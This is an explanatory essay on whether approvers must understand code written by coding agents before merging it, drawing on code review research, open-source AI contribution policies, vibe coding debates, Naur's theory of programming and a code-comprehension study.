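# Whether approvers must understand agent-written code before merging it

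## What a merge approval decides and what understanding a change means

Programmers working on the same software keep its code in a shared codebase, and many teams do not let anyone change it alone. Someone submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, for review. A colleague reads it, may ask for corrections, and approves it. The team then merges it, adding the changes to the shared codebase. The approver is the person whose recorded approval allows the merge.

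For decades people wrote code changes themselves, but now a coding agent often writes them. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs tests and proposes changes with little step-by-step direction. Experienced programmers disagree about whether the approver has to understand what the agent wrote. Some of the disagreement is about what "understand" means and what an approval means.

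A review tool records that someone approved a change, but the team decides what that approval means. The code review chapter of Google's book on software engineering divides approval into three parts. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase confirms that the change belongs there, considering whether the team has the expertise to maintain it. Someone trained in the programming language's conventions confirms the style. One reviewer usually covers all three, and an author who owns the code and has the training needs only the first confirmation from someone else. A Google approval therefore includes a claim that other people can understand the code. If a team hasn't written down what approval means, two approvers can mean different things by it.

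### One small change, written by a person and then by an agent

Take an online shop that charges customers' cards through a payment company. When the payment company is slow, the customer sees an error. The fix is to try again:

```diff
 def charge(order):
-    return gateway.charge(order.card, order.total, timeout=10)
+    key = new_key()
+    for attempt in range(3):
+        try:
+            return gateway.charge(order.card, order.total, timeout=10, key=key)
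+        except Timeout:
+            if attempt == 2:
+                raise
```

Programmers call this display a diff. The line with a minus sign goes out and the seven with plus signs come in.

Suppose first that a person writes the change. A support worker reports the errors and a developer takes the job. She reads the payment code, looks up how the payment company handles repeated charges, writes the seven lines on a branch (a working copy apart from the shared code) and opens a pull request with a short description. The required check then starts. This is an automated run, usually of the tests, that must pass before a merge. The approver reads the diff and asks why the code tries three times and not five. She answers, or changes the number. He approves, and she merges.

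*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes nearly the same sequence at Google, using logs of about nine million reviewed changes. A change's author previews the diff and automated analysis results, reviewers comment, the author revises, and a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". More than 80% of changes went through at most one round of corrections. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, so the payment example is somewhat smaller than typical.

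Now suppose an agent writes the change. The requester, the person who tells the agent what to do, types "retry the charge when the payment company times out." The agent reads the files, produces the same seven lines, runs the tests, writes a description and opens the pull request. The next steps depend on the platform. On GitHub, where many teams host their code, the platform's own agent is part of a product called Copilot. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says that this agent can push only to its own branches and that every required check still applies to its work. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that, by default, automated workflows on the agent's pull request don't run until a person clicks to allow them. If the repository requires approvals, the requester's own approval doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve.

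That last rule puts the requester in roughly the position of an author, who needs somebody else's agreement. But the requester may know nothing about the change beyond the sentence that started it. The developer in the first version had read the surrounding code and looked up the payment company's rules before she wrote a line, so she came to review already knowing what the approver still had to learn. Google's chapter describes review as typically the first chance for someone other than the author to inspect a change. When an agent writes the change, review may be the first chance for any person to inspect it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) quotes one developer who described reviewing an agent's work as being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The remark comes from a study of forum threads about "AI slop", so it is evidence of a grievance and not of how often this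 happens.

Osmani also explains how the author's knowledge gets lost. Agents weigh options as they work, often visibly, but the tools usually discard that reasoning once the diff exists. Even when somebody keeps it, it covers how to carry out the task, not whether the task was the right one. Osmani regards the discarded reasoning as a tooling problem and suggests having the agent record what it was trying to do and what it ruled out, then attaching that record to the pull request.

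The approver need not be the first person to read the code. The programmer Willison argues in *Anti-patterns* that requesters should do the first review themselves, and should not file pull requests with agent code they have not reviewed or agent-written descriptions they have not checked. GitHub's approval rule only prevents requesters' approvals of their own pull requests from counting; it does not enforce these practices.

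An AI system may also review the code before a person does. These automated reviewers examine a proposed change and report faults or approve it. In October 2026 Willison (2026) quoted the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as saying that most of its changes go through at least one round of review and repair by Claude before anyone asks a person to look. In late August GitHub (2026) extended its automated reviewer to pull requests written by bots, including its own agent. Five days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number, and can limit it to certain files. The feature is off by default and still in public preview. Together, the two updates appear to allow a merge in which AI systems both wrote and approved the code. By contrast, GitHub's *Code review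 in the age of AI* promised in 2025 that developers would always make the final decision.

### Four things a person can know about seven lines

Someone who claims to understand the payment change could mean any of four things, and some of them can be true without the others.

One thing to understand about a change is its purpose, or what it should do. Here, when the payment company does not answer in time, the shop should try again before it shows an error. An approver can learn this from the support worker's report without reading any code. The approver can also dispute it, and might argue that the shop should tell the customer the payment is pending and sort it out later. Reading the retry loop can't settle which behavior is better.

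An approver can also understand the mechanism, which is how the code does it. The loop runs at most three times. If a charge succeeds, the function returns immediately. If the first or second try times out, the function tries again. If the third times out, the function passes the timeout to the caller as an error. An approver who has followed this can predict cases that the description leaves out. For example, the function will not try again if the payment company declines the card, because a decline is not a timeout.

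The reasons behind the code are harder to see. The line that makes `key` is above the loop so that every try carries the same key, which lets the payment company recognise a repeat and charge only once. Without this, a retry after a timeout could charge the customer again, because the payment company may have charged the card even though its reply was lost. If someone moved the line into the loop, the code would still run and retry, and it would probably still pass its tests if they use a stand-in for the payment company that ignores keys, but it would charge some customers twice. A reviewer could not learn this from the diff, though the developer who put the line there could have explained it in a sentence. There may be no reason for the choice of three tries, which is also useful to know before somebody changes the number.

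The last part of understanding the change is knowing what else it could break. A call that used to time out after 10 seconds can now take 30. Suppose that the web server in front of the shop stops waiting after 20 seconds and shows an error page. The third try is still running and may succeed. If it does, and the customer has pressed the button again, she pays twice, because the function made a new key for the second press. The 20-second limit is in a configuration file that the diff doesn't show, so an approver could explain all seven lines, including the placement of the key, and still miss the problem.

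GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* advises reviewers to supply this wider view because, it says, they have the full picture of the repository and the agent does not. Its example, agents writing new helper functions that duplicate existing ones, is less serious than a double charge. Many reviewers, however, do not know the whole repository either.

Practitioners' complaints about agent-written changes fall fairly well along these lines. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 of them, and 158 described AI-authored pull requests as harder to approve than human ones. Of those, 40.5% pointed to missing project context, which is mostly a matter of knock-on effects. Unclear intent or rationale troubled 29.7%, and 29.1% named code that looks right and is wrong, a failure of mechanism. (One answer could count under several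 headings.)

In the same survey, reviewers chose what most often convinces them to approve a change. For human-written changes, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour and 28.5% chose their own ability to reason through the critical cases. For AI-written changes, 55.2% chose their own reasoning and 23.8% chose the tests. Fewer reviewers also ask for clarification when checking difficult logic in AI-written changes (50.0%, against 70.9% for human-written ones), and reading the description for intent ranks lower among the things they spend time on. So with AI-written changes, reviewers report working out the mechanism themselves and relying less on anyone to tell them the purpose and the reasons. These are self-reports, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than an observer would, but the answers are useful as a statement of what practitioners think an approval ought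 to rest on.

### What review was for before agents

The two best-known studies of code review inside large companies found that it has uses besides catching faults. An approver's understanding of a change may therefore matter even when it doesn't help catch faults.

Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft for their 2013 paper, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They observed and interviewed 17 people doing code reviews, sorted 570 review comments by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Of the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason for review, and 39% gave improving the code in ways that do not affect correctness, such as readability and consistency with the team's standards. Far fewer put sharing knowledge (8%) or keeping the team aware of changes (9%) first, though all but one of the people interviewed mentioned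 learning unprompted.

The comments did not match the survey. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% concerned code improvements. The second largest category was understanding, in which reviewers asked what a change was for and authors answered. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the change is the main difficulty of review, and their interviewees said the reason for a change was the hardest part to understand. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review, followed by proposing alternative solutions. This may explain the low count of defects, because reviewers who do not understand a change well enough to comment on anything else would comment on its formatting. The explanation is plausible, but the study does not prove it, since a codebase with few serious defects would also produce few comments about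 them.

Of the programmers, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. One said that reviewing a small change in unfamiliar code can require reading far more code than the change contains. The payment example is such a change.

The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. A second purpose was to make sure that more than one person knew each piece of code, so that the knowledge stayed when somebody left. Catching bugs was a secondary benefit. When the researchers asked 44 engineers about a recent review, only 2 said that the comments had found a bug, yet all 44 agreed that review at Google was valuable. Expectations also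 varied with who was reviewing whom. Reid's notes on the study, *Modern code review*, list education and maintaining norms for a project lead, education and preventing accidents among teammates, and gatekeeping between teams.

These purposes need understanding in different ways. An approver who understands how a change works and what else it affects will find more defects, but that purpose would still be served if a machine found the same defects without anyone understanding the change. Keeping to standards needs little understanding, and Google had automated much of that work well before coding agents. But spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of its codebase are themselves a matter of people knowing things, so a review that leaves nobody better informed fails at both, even if it catches many bugs.

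Monperrus (2026) disputes this in *The End of Code Review*. He takes the same four purposes (defects, standards, knowledge, awareness) and argues that agents can serve all of them more cheaply than people. For knowledge, he proposes that agents write explanations and summaries on demand at the moment of merging. This would produce more documentation than a busy colleague does, but it would produce knowledge only if somebody read it. Monperrus, who gathers existing evidence and reports no new study, does not show that anybody would. He concedes that informal conversation between colleagues would shrink and that teams would need pair programming or mentoring to replace it.

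### Who has to understand

There are three positions here, and people who argue about agent-written code often slide from one to another.

The strictest position is that the approver must understand the change. In the shop example, the colleague who approves the retry must be able to explain why the key is above the loop. Google's definition of an approval is close to this position.

A looser demand is that somebody must understand the change, though not necessarily the approver. The approver may rely on someone else who has studied it, such as the requester or the owner of the payment code, but must make sure that such a person exists. Willison's demand on requesters is of this kind, as is the explanation rule, the norm that nobody commits code they could not explain to somebody else.

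Another view is that nobody needs to understand a change if tests and automated reviewers have passed it. Vibe coding drops most of the checking too. Developers accept generated code without reading it and judge it only by whether the program seems to work. Monperrus, by contrast, wants agents to check changes thoroughly and keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

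The difference between the strictest position and the looser one seldom mattered when people wrote the code. If the approver at the shop had approved the retry carelessly, the developer who wrote it would still have known about the key. But when an agent writes the retry and the requester hasn't read it, a careless approval means that nobody knows about the key.

Each position also has to specify which kind of understanding it requires. Hardly anyone would approve a change without knowing its purpose, and hardly anyone can promise to know all its knock-on effects, so most of the dispute is about the mechanism and the reasons. It is also about which changes approvers must understand, and size is a poor guide to that. Monperrus lists bug fixes among the routine commits for which an agent's sign-off is enough, and high-risk changes among those that still need a person. The seven-line retry fits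 both categories, because it is a bug fix that can charge a customer twice.

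## Choosing between explaining every change and accepting code unread

The two opposed norms come from short pieces that two experienced programmers published within seven weeks of each other in early 2025. Each man was describing how he worked, not writing a rule for a team.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a social media post. O'Toole (2025), in *Word*, dates the post to 2 February 2025 from its time stamp, while Willison gives 6 February. Karpathy dictated requests to a coding tool, some as small as halving the padding on a sidebar, and always clicked "Accept All". "I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote. His account mentions no separate approver. He pasted error messages back without comment, which usually fixed the fault. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew until he could no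 longer follow it without reading it at length. He thought this approach was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

People soon began using the term "vibe coding" for other things. By late March, Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) described it as a way for people who can't program to make apps and websites, and its headline repeated a chief executive's claim that ten engineers could now do the work of 100. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, objected that people were using the term for any code written with AI help, reviewed or not.

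In the same post, Willison wrote that for production-quality work, he would not commit code to his repository "if I couldn't explain exactly what it does to somebody else". If a person has reviewed the model's code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it, he calls that software development, regardless of who typed it. His reason is that a developer's job includes producing code that other people can understand and continue developing.

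He had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments and wanted people who had never programmed to be able to build their own tools, but he set conditions. The stakes should be low enough that a bug can't cost anybody money or damage their reputation. Anyone whose code handles passwords, access keys or private data needs to know how it works. The program shouldn't burden other people's services with requests, and its owner should be careful with services that charge by use, because some people had reportedly run up bills of thousands of dollars.

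In March 2025 Karpathy and Willison disagreed less than their slogans suggest, because Karpathy was leaving code unread in weekend projects and Willison was requiring an explanation for production code. The payment retry counts as production code, since it spends other people's money and sends repeated requests to another company's service.

Willison's wording is narrow, because "what it does" covers how the code works but not its knock-on effects. The "somebody else" is imaginary when a person works alone, since nobody asks for the explanation.

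### How LLVM turned the rule into a policy

Open-source projects have had to write the rule down because they receive changes from strangers. One such project is LLVM, a set of components for building compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run. It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code* lists Rust and Swift among the languages that use LLVM, so a bad merge there can affect software far beyond the project itself.

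LLVM lets contributors use any tool they like, provided there is a "human in the loop". Contributors must read and review everything a large language model (the kind of AI system inside a coding agent) produces before they ask anyone else to review it. The rule covers design proposals, bug reports and review comments as well as code. The contributor counts as the author and is fully accountable.

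Contributors must also be confident that their work is worth the time of the maintainers, who look after the project and decide what goes into it. They must be able to answer questions during review, so under this policy the explanation rule means explaining the code to another person. If somebody submitted the payment retry to such a project, a reviewer could ask why the key is above the loop, and the contributor couldn't just say that the agent put it there.

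LLVM advises newcomers to start with small contributions that they can "fully understand". The policy's opening statement requires other contributors to read and review AI-generated code and answer questions about it, and reviewers decide how good the answers have to be. The policy also discourages contributors from passing a maintainer's comments straight to an LLM. It forbids using AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", which exist more to help newcomers learn the codebase than to get the fixes made.

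The remaining clauses mostly help reviewers. The policy asks contributors to label work that contains a lot of generated content. LLVM strongly recommends that they write the pull request description themselves, covering the motivation, the approach, the expected impact and anything they are unsure of. These are close to the purpose, mechanism and knock-on effects in the payment example. Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval. When a maintainer thinks a change breaks the policy, they paste a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it. They can also label the change "extractive", meaning that it takes more review time than its value to the project justifies, and moderators can lock the conversation if nothing improves.

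In its drafts, LLVM first tried to limit the size of contributions. The message that accompanied the change, *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (2026), explains that better tools had lowered the skill needed to make a plausible contribution, and that nuisance contributions had become a burden. *LLVM AI tool policy: start small, no slop* (Kleckner, 2025), a draft posted by the maintainer Reid Kleckner, told contributors to understand everything they submitted and encouraged newcomers to stay below 150 added lines, not counting tests. Kleckner called the number "completely arbitrary" and said he had based it on a look at recent changes.

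Participants in the thread found several problems with it. A new contributor might work for a company whose engineers had already reviewed a much larger change, and splitting that change up would help nobody. Reviewers also didn't want to count lines. One participant thought newcomers should not generate code with AI at all because, unlike established contributors, they could not judge the output. Another doubted that experience was enough. He used AI when he was lazy, when he didn't know how to do something or when he had a large piece of code to reorganise, and in all of those cases he was less able than usual to review the result. If that is common, people ask agents to write code in the situations where they are least able to explain it.

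After meetings with contributors, Kleckner started a new thread, *LLVM AI tool policy: human in the loop* (Kleckner, 2025). He replaced the line limit and the vague idea of "owning" a contribution with duties to review the work and answer questions about it. He wrote that nobody should be in the position of saying "I don't know, an LLM did it".

The new draft drew objections too. One participant wanted a formal way to request exceptions for narrow maintenance tools, and Kant (2025), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, pointed to another project that had one. Others thought this could wait. The published policy now has one exception, for a bot that uses LLMs to help maintain one set of build files. So even a project built around human review has agreed in advance that some generated changes can be submitted without a contributor reading them first.

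### Stricter and looser projects

The Linux kernel has a more direct version of the rule. Its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* require submitters to "understand and to be able to defend everything" they submit, and maintainers may reject the work of anyone who can't, without reviewing it in detail. A maintainer may also ask a submitter to explain a change further, to check that the submitter understands it. If a short set of prompts produced most of the code, the submitter should include them. The guidelines don't cover spelling fixes, renamed variables or other mechanical edits.

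*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reproduces a stricter policy from Ghostty, a terminal program. It turns away anyone who can't explain what their changes do and how they interact with the rest of the system "without the aid of AI tools". A requester who could explain all seven lines of the retry but had never looked at the web server's settings would meet Willison's standard but not Ghostty's, because they couldn't explain how the retry affects the rest of the system.

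OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, is looser in tone. According to a copy of its contribution guide, the project welcomes "vibe-coded" pull requests and lets contributors mark them as untested, but contributors must confirm that they understand what the code does. That requirement hardly fits Willison's sense of "vibe-coded", which is code that nobody has reviewed. The project probably means "written with AI", the shift in meaning that Willison complained about. OpenClaw wants contributors to claim much the same understanding as LLVM does, though confirming it in a pull request is easier than answering a reviewer's question.

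Some projects ban generated code for reasons that go beyond whether the submitter can explain it. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) cites concerns about copyright, ethics and quality. The Zig project bans LLM help with pull requests, even for a submitter who could explain every line. Loris Cro, of the Zig Software Foundation, defends the ban in *Contributor Poker and AI* by arguing that reviewing a newcomer's work is a bet on the newcomer, and that people who rely on LLMs are a worse bet than the many who don't. Willison (2026) called his piece the best case he had seen for a blanket ban. According to a passage that members of a Haskell forum discussed in *Interesting LLM policy for the Zig language*, even a perfect pull request written with an LLM would fail, because reviewing it would not help the team gain a trustworthy contributor.

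QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, had banned AI-generated contributions on copyright grounds. In *docs/devel*, Bonzini (2026) proposed in May 2026 to allow AI for a few kinds of change, including bug fixes of up to 20 lines, if contributors could explain the changes and their rationale. The seven-line payment retry would fall well within the size limit, but explaining its rationale, such as why the key is above the loop, would be harder.

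The widest count of such rules comes from Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. They searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub, added 36 well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 AI policies. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, 14.9% forbid it, and 67.3% require high human involvement. That last category includes any demand for human review, understanding, testing or something similar, so it doesn't show how many projects have adopted the explanation rule. The search found policies for only 245 of the 2,000 repositories.

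### The submitter's duty and the approver's

Nearly all these rules apply to the person who submits a change and set no requirement for what the person who approves it must understand. The count has the same focus, because Hora and colleagues define an AI policy as rules on AI use "for contributors".

LLVM requires contributors to read and review their code and answer questions about it. It lets maintainers judge whether a contribution complies and gives them a procedure for when it doesn't, but it sets no standard for what they must know before approving one. Kleckner's first draft allowed reviewers to use AI for help, but not to automate the whole review or let AI make the final decision on whether to accept a change. The second draft and the current policy omit this clause. The ban on agents acting without human approval would still seem to stop an agent from approving a change by itself,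 but a person who approved a change without reading it would break no clause of the policy.

Someone in the first thread described a hypothetical case where this goes wrong. A company pays a person to add a feature to LLVM, and he generates a poor pull request. Two maintainers and a coworker review it. The maintainers label it extractive and withdraw to save time. The coworker, whose managers require AI tools, sees nothing wrong and approves it, so the change is ready to merge. This would require nothing unusual, and a stricter duty on the submitter wouldn't prevent it if the coworker didn't enforce that duty.

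The Linux kernel defines the approver's role in a separate document, *Submitting patches*, which also covers human-written patches. People who add a "Reviewed-by" line to a change declare that they have carried out a technical review, are satisfied with the submitter's replies to their questions, and believe the change is worthwhile and free of known issues that would count against it. They expressly don't guarantee that it works. A lighter mark, "Acked-by", records acceptance after at least some review, and may cover only the part of the change that touches the reviewer's own code. So a kernel submitter must be able to defend everything, while a reviewer vouches for having examined the change and questioned its submitter. Hora and Robbes quote the makers of uv, a tool for installing Python packages, as saying that contributors are responsible for the code they publish and the project's own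 team is responsible for what it merges and releases.

What a rule asks of an approver therefore depends on whether the approver is also the requester.

The approver is sometimes also the requester, as when a developer works alone or a team lets people merge their own agents' work. Under the explanation rule, she then has the submitter's duty to read the change and be able to explain it. But nobody will ask her to explain it, so the rule depends on her honesty about whether she could. Under vibe coding, she judges the program by running it. If only she uses the program, the bugs affect only her. If she runs the shop, she might try the retry once on a slow connection, see the charge go through and merge the change, and her customers would find the double charges.

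Under the explanation rule, an approver other than the requester has someone to question and grounds for refusing the change. The rule doesn't specify whether the approver must understand the change himself or may rely on the requester. If he relies on the requester, he needs some reason to believe that the requester understands it, because, as Bonzini puts it, a reviewer can no longer assume that the submitter "has reasoned through every line".

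With vibe coding, the requester hasn't read the change, so either the approver reads it or nobody does. If the approver reads it, the requester has saved time by using the approver's, which is what LLVM calls extractive. Karpathy's arrangement made sense for one person on a weekend project, but it doesn't work for a shared codebase unless the team decides that some changes need no reader.

### Willison stops reading every line

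In May 2026, Willison reported that he was no longer following his own explanation rule. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) uses "agentic engineering" for professionals' use of coding agents, which he had thought quite separate from vibe coding. But as the agents became more reliable, he stopped reviewing every line they wrote, even for production. For example, when he asks Claude Code for a web endpoint that runs a database query and returns the results, he says he knows it will get this right, and he has it add tests and documentation. He also reports feeling guilty, and asks whether it is responsible to use code in production that he hasn't reviewed.

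He defends the habit by saying he has begun to treat agents like other teams in a large organisation. If another team hands over a service that resizes images, he reads the documentation, resizes some images and starts building on the service. He reads its code only if something goes wrong.

This argument has some merit. Programmers have always relied on code they haven't read, including libraries and compilers. If somebody had to understand every line a program depends on, software development would have stopped long before agents arrived. Willison's explanation rule covered only the code he committed to his own repository.

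The comparison is weakest on who knows the code. Someone on the image team wrote or at least maintains the resizing service, and will respond when it fails. When an agent writes an endpoint that Willison doesn't read, nobody is in that position. Willison also owns the agent's code, whereas the image team would still own the resizing service. His users haven't read his code either, and they rely on his reputation as he relied on the image team's.

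Willison writes that a team that ships rubbish damages its reputation, which gives it a reason to be careful. Claude Code, he says, has no professional reputation and can't take accountability for what it has done. It does have a record of doing straightforward tasks well, but that is evidence about similar tasks. A hundred good database endpoints show little about whether an agent will notice that a customer may press the payment button twice.

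He also warns of the "normalization of deviance", in which people skip a precaution, see no harm follow and come to treat skipping it as normal. Each time an agent gets something right without his watching closely, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment. The problem is worse than he suggests, because a person who hasn't read the code knows only that nothing has visibly failed, not that the code was right. Reading the code only after something goes wrong works when an image comes out the wrong size, but with the payment retry, the first sign of trouble might be on a customer's bank statement.

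His admission shows how hard the explanation rule is to keep when the agent is usually right, even for the person who wrote the rule. It doesn't show that the rule was mistaken. He is one programmer with 25 years of experience, uneasily reporting his own practice, and he is most confident about routine code whose correct form he already knows. He still calls vibe coding "grossly irresponsible" in software for other people. He also hasn't clearly contradicted his demand that requesters review agent code before sending it to colleagues, because that demand protects colleagues' time, and no colleague is involved when he is both requester and approver. Either way, his users are exposed to any mistakes in code he doesn't review.

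### Reasons for each norm

Speed is the oldest argument for leaving code unread. Reviewers are under real pressure, even if the chief executive's claim about ten engineers doing the work of 100 is an unmeasured boast. Willison asks what else breaks when a developer goes from producing 200 lines a day to 2,000, given that the software development process was designed around the lower figure. If people read no faster, that developer creates ten times as much reading. A team that insists on an explanation of every line will lose much of the time the agent saved.

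There is also a persuasive case for checking less carefully when people would notice a mistake soon and could undo it, such as an ugly sidebar. Careful checking was worthwhile when a change took days to write, but an agent can replace a wrong one in minutes. It can replace the retry just as quickly, but the shop still has to find the customers it charged twice and refund them.

Because the tools had become more reliable, Bonzini thought a complete ban was harder to justify, and Willison stopped reading the code. LLVM's maintainers tightened their rules because of the same improvement. When tools were poor, a contributor who didn't understand the code usually produced something obviously broken, which a reviewer could reject at a glance. With better tools, the same contributor can produce plausible code that the reviewer has to study to find out whether it is right. An agent can therefore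 make fewer mistakes on average while the remaining ones take longer to find.

The explanation rule also excludes some would-be contributors. One participant in the LLVM discussion of the second draft complained that it kept out non-programmers who wanted to contribute changes made with AI, and said that those who wanted the restriction should have to prove it was needed. Someone replied that LLVM underlies the code running on most of the world's computers. This potential harm to other users is the strongest reason for somebody to understand a change, and it applies regardless of who submits the change or how busy the reviewers are. It is also a reason to treat changes differently, since a mistake in a personal tool harms only its owner. Many companies now sort changes by risk for this reason, and Monperrus would let agents approve the routine ones.

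Maintainers' time matters most in open source, where anyone can send a change and a few people must deal with all of them. LWN reports that when Linux kernel developers discussed AI contributions, one fear was that submitters would be unable to explain their code and would pass every question back to the tool. Inside a company, a requester can still waste an approver's time, but the two usually know each other, so the approver is likely to complain directly.

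Making someone accountable for code doesn't ensure that they understand it. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the submitter's right to contribute the code. A person has to add it and take full responsibility. But people can take responsibility for code they have never read, and having someone to blame for a change doesn't mean that person could repair it. A participant in Kleckner's second thread pointed out that a company can dismiss somebody who misuses AI, but an open-source project can't do that to members of the public. That may be why open-source projects ask for understanding before the merge. A company can punish a careless approver afterwards, but it will still need somebody who knows how the code works when the retry starts charging people twice.

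## Finding a person who knows the code when an agent wrote it

When a person wrote the payment retry, the shop also had someone who could answer questions about it. The developer could tell the approver why the key is above the loop. If she had considered using one key per order, so that a second press of the button would repeat the same charge, she could explain why she decided against it. If the shop changed payment companies a year later, she could adapt the function without working it out again.

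A programmer who writes a change knows about it because she made the decisions, whether or not she is good at reviewing code. After an ordinary approval, two people knew something about the change, and the programmer usually knew more than the approver. When an agent writes the code, the team is left with the code and whatever record somebody kept after the session ends. The approver may then be the only person who knows anything about the code, and he knows only what he learned from reading it.

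### What Naur thought the text leaves out

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up while they write, and that the program's text is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom people who have a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. The explanation rule requires some of these abilities. Naur also expected the programmer to know how to change the program when the world changes.

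According to Naur, a programmer with the theory knows how each part of a program corresponds to something outside it. The shop's developer knows, for example, that a timeout doesn't prove the charge failed. She also knows why each part is the way it is, and she can see how a new demand resembles what the program already does. If the shop starts taking a deposit and a final payment on one order, she will see that, unlike a charge and its retry, these are two separate charges and need different keys.

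His main example is a compiler that one group of programmers wrote and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language on another computer. The second group had the annotated program text, full documentation, a lot of written discussion of the design and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases they still proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. These patches would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, but the first group spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years, a member of the first group learned that the original structure was still visible, but that later additions had made it ineffective.

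Naur took no measurements and relied on two cases that he knew from his own experience or from people directly involved. Both concern large programs; one is an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. They support the modest claim that the builders of a large program know useful things that even good documentation doesn't convey. When the code is only seven lines long, the developer could give the reason for the key's position in a comment, and most readers would understand it.

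He also made a stronger claim, that nobody could ever write the theory down in full. Using the theory means recognising that a new situation is similar to an old one, and he thought that skill, like recognising a face, could not be reduced to rules. He called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up, and said that reviving it from its documents alone was "strictly impossible". He advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. Agents have made rewriting easier, but a team that has an agent do the rewriting still has nobody who holds the theory.

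### Code has always outlived its authors

One could object that teams have always inherited code from people who left. Companies keep running and changing such programs, sometimes for decades, so that work can't depend on the original programmers as much as Naur suggests.

Naur had part of an answer. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when somebody asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. In his account, a program stays alive after its original programmers leave if new programmers work alongside people who already have the theory, and learn from them how the program fits its surroundings and how to handle its odd behaviour. On this view, the program's survival depends on whether the newcomers overlapped with anybody who knew the code.

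The objection still counts against his stronger claim. The second compiler group produced the compiler they wanted, and maintainers can work out old code, though slowly, by reading it, running it and breaking it.

Agent-written code differs from ordinary inherited code mainly in how early the knowledge of it is lost. An employee who leaves has usually stayed through the code's first months in use, and some colleagues have reviewed it or repaired it with her. An agent's session may end before any customer has used the code. A team that merges such changes unread takes on unfamiliar code every day, without any period of working alongside its author.

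Naur's reasons for insisting on a human also look weaker than they did. He was arguing against the idea that programmers could work by following rules, but language models learn from examples instead of following written rules. His argument therefore doesn't rule out an agent that could answer questions about the payment code as well as the developer could, though it gives no reason to think today's agents can. An agent in a new session, without a record of the old one, starts from the code and documents, as the second compiler group did, but without the advice that group received.

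### How well people know code they had a model write

When an agent wrote the code, the person who requested the change is the natural candidate to replace the author as the one who knows it. She knows the purpose of the change because she asked for it, but how much else she knows depends on what she did after making the request. The best measurements so far are of people who worked through the code with a chat model.

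Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant received three small Java tasks: removing a final line break from a text, turning percentages into grades and calculating an invoice. They wrote one solution themselves, produced another with the help of a chat model, and only read the description of the third task. The researchers varied which task went with which condition and did not reveal the real subject of the study, so that nobody would memorise the code.

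Both solutions had to pass a set of tests. The experimenter then added four small faults, called mutations, to each solution, such as a changed comparison or a number that was off by one. Participants searched for the mutations without running the code or looking anything up. They also searched a ready-made solution to the third task, which had five mutations.

| | Self-written | Written with the chat model | Unseen |
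|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per mutation, plain average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per mutation, modelled | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Marked places that were not mutations | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The modelled times adjust for differences between people, tasks and task order, and they reduce the effect of a few very slow searches. People's modelled times on generated code were much closer to their times on their own code than to their times on unseen code. The difference between generated and unseen code is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between self-written and generated code is less certain. The model estimates that people were 21.7% faster on their own code, with a plausible range of about 1% to 38%. Oertel and colleagues ran no significance test on the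 shares of mutations found, and the 88.5% and 80% are plain averages from a small group.

Some of the authors' advantage came from memory. Participants said they had found 59.3% of the mutations in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in generated code. Memory helps an author notice later changes to the code, but not faults that were there from the start, because the code the author remembers already contains them.

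Participants who kept more of the model's code word for word, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer per mutation afterwards, and doing both slowed them by more than the sum of the two effects. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One said that the tests had passed and the rest was "a problem for my future self". The screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how people checked the two kinds of code, so participants don't seem to have used the time they saved for extra checking.

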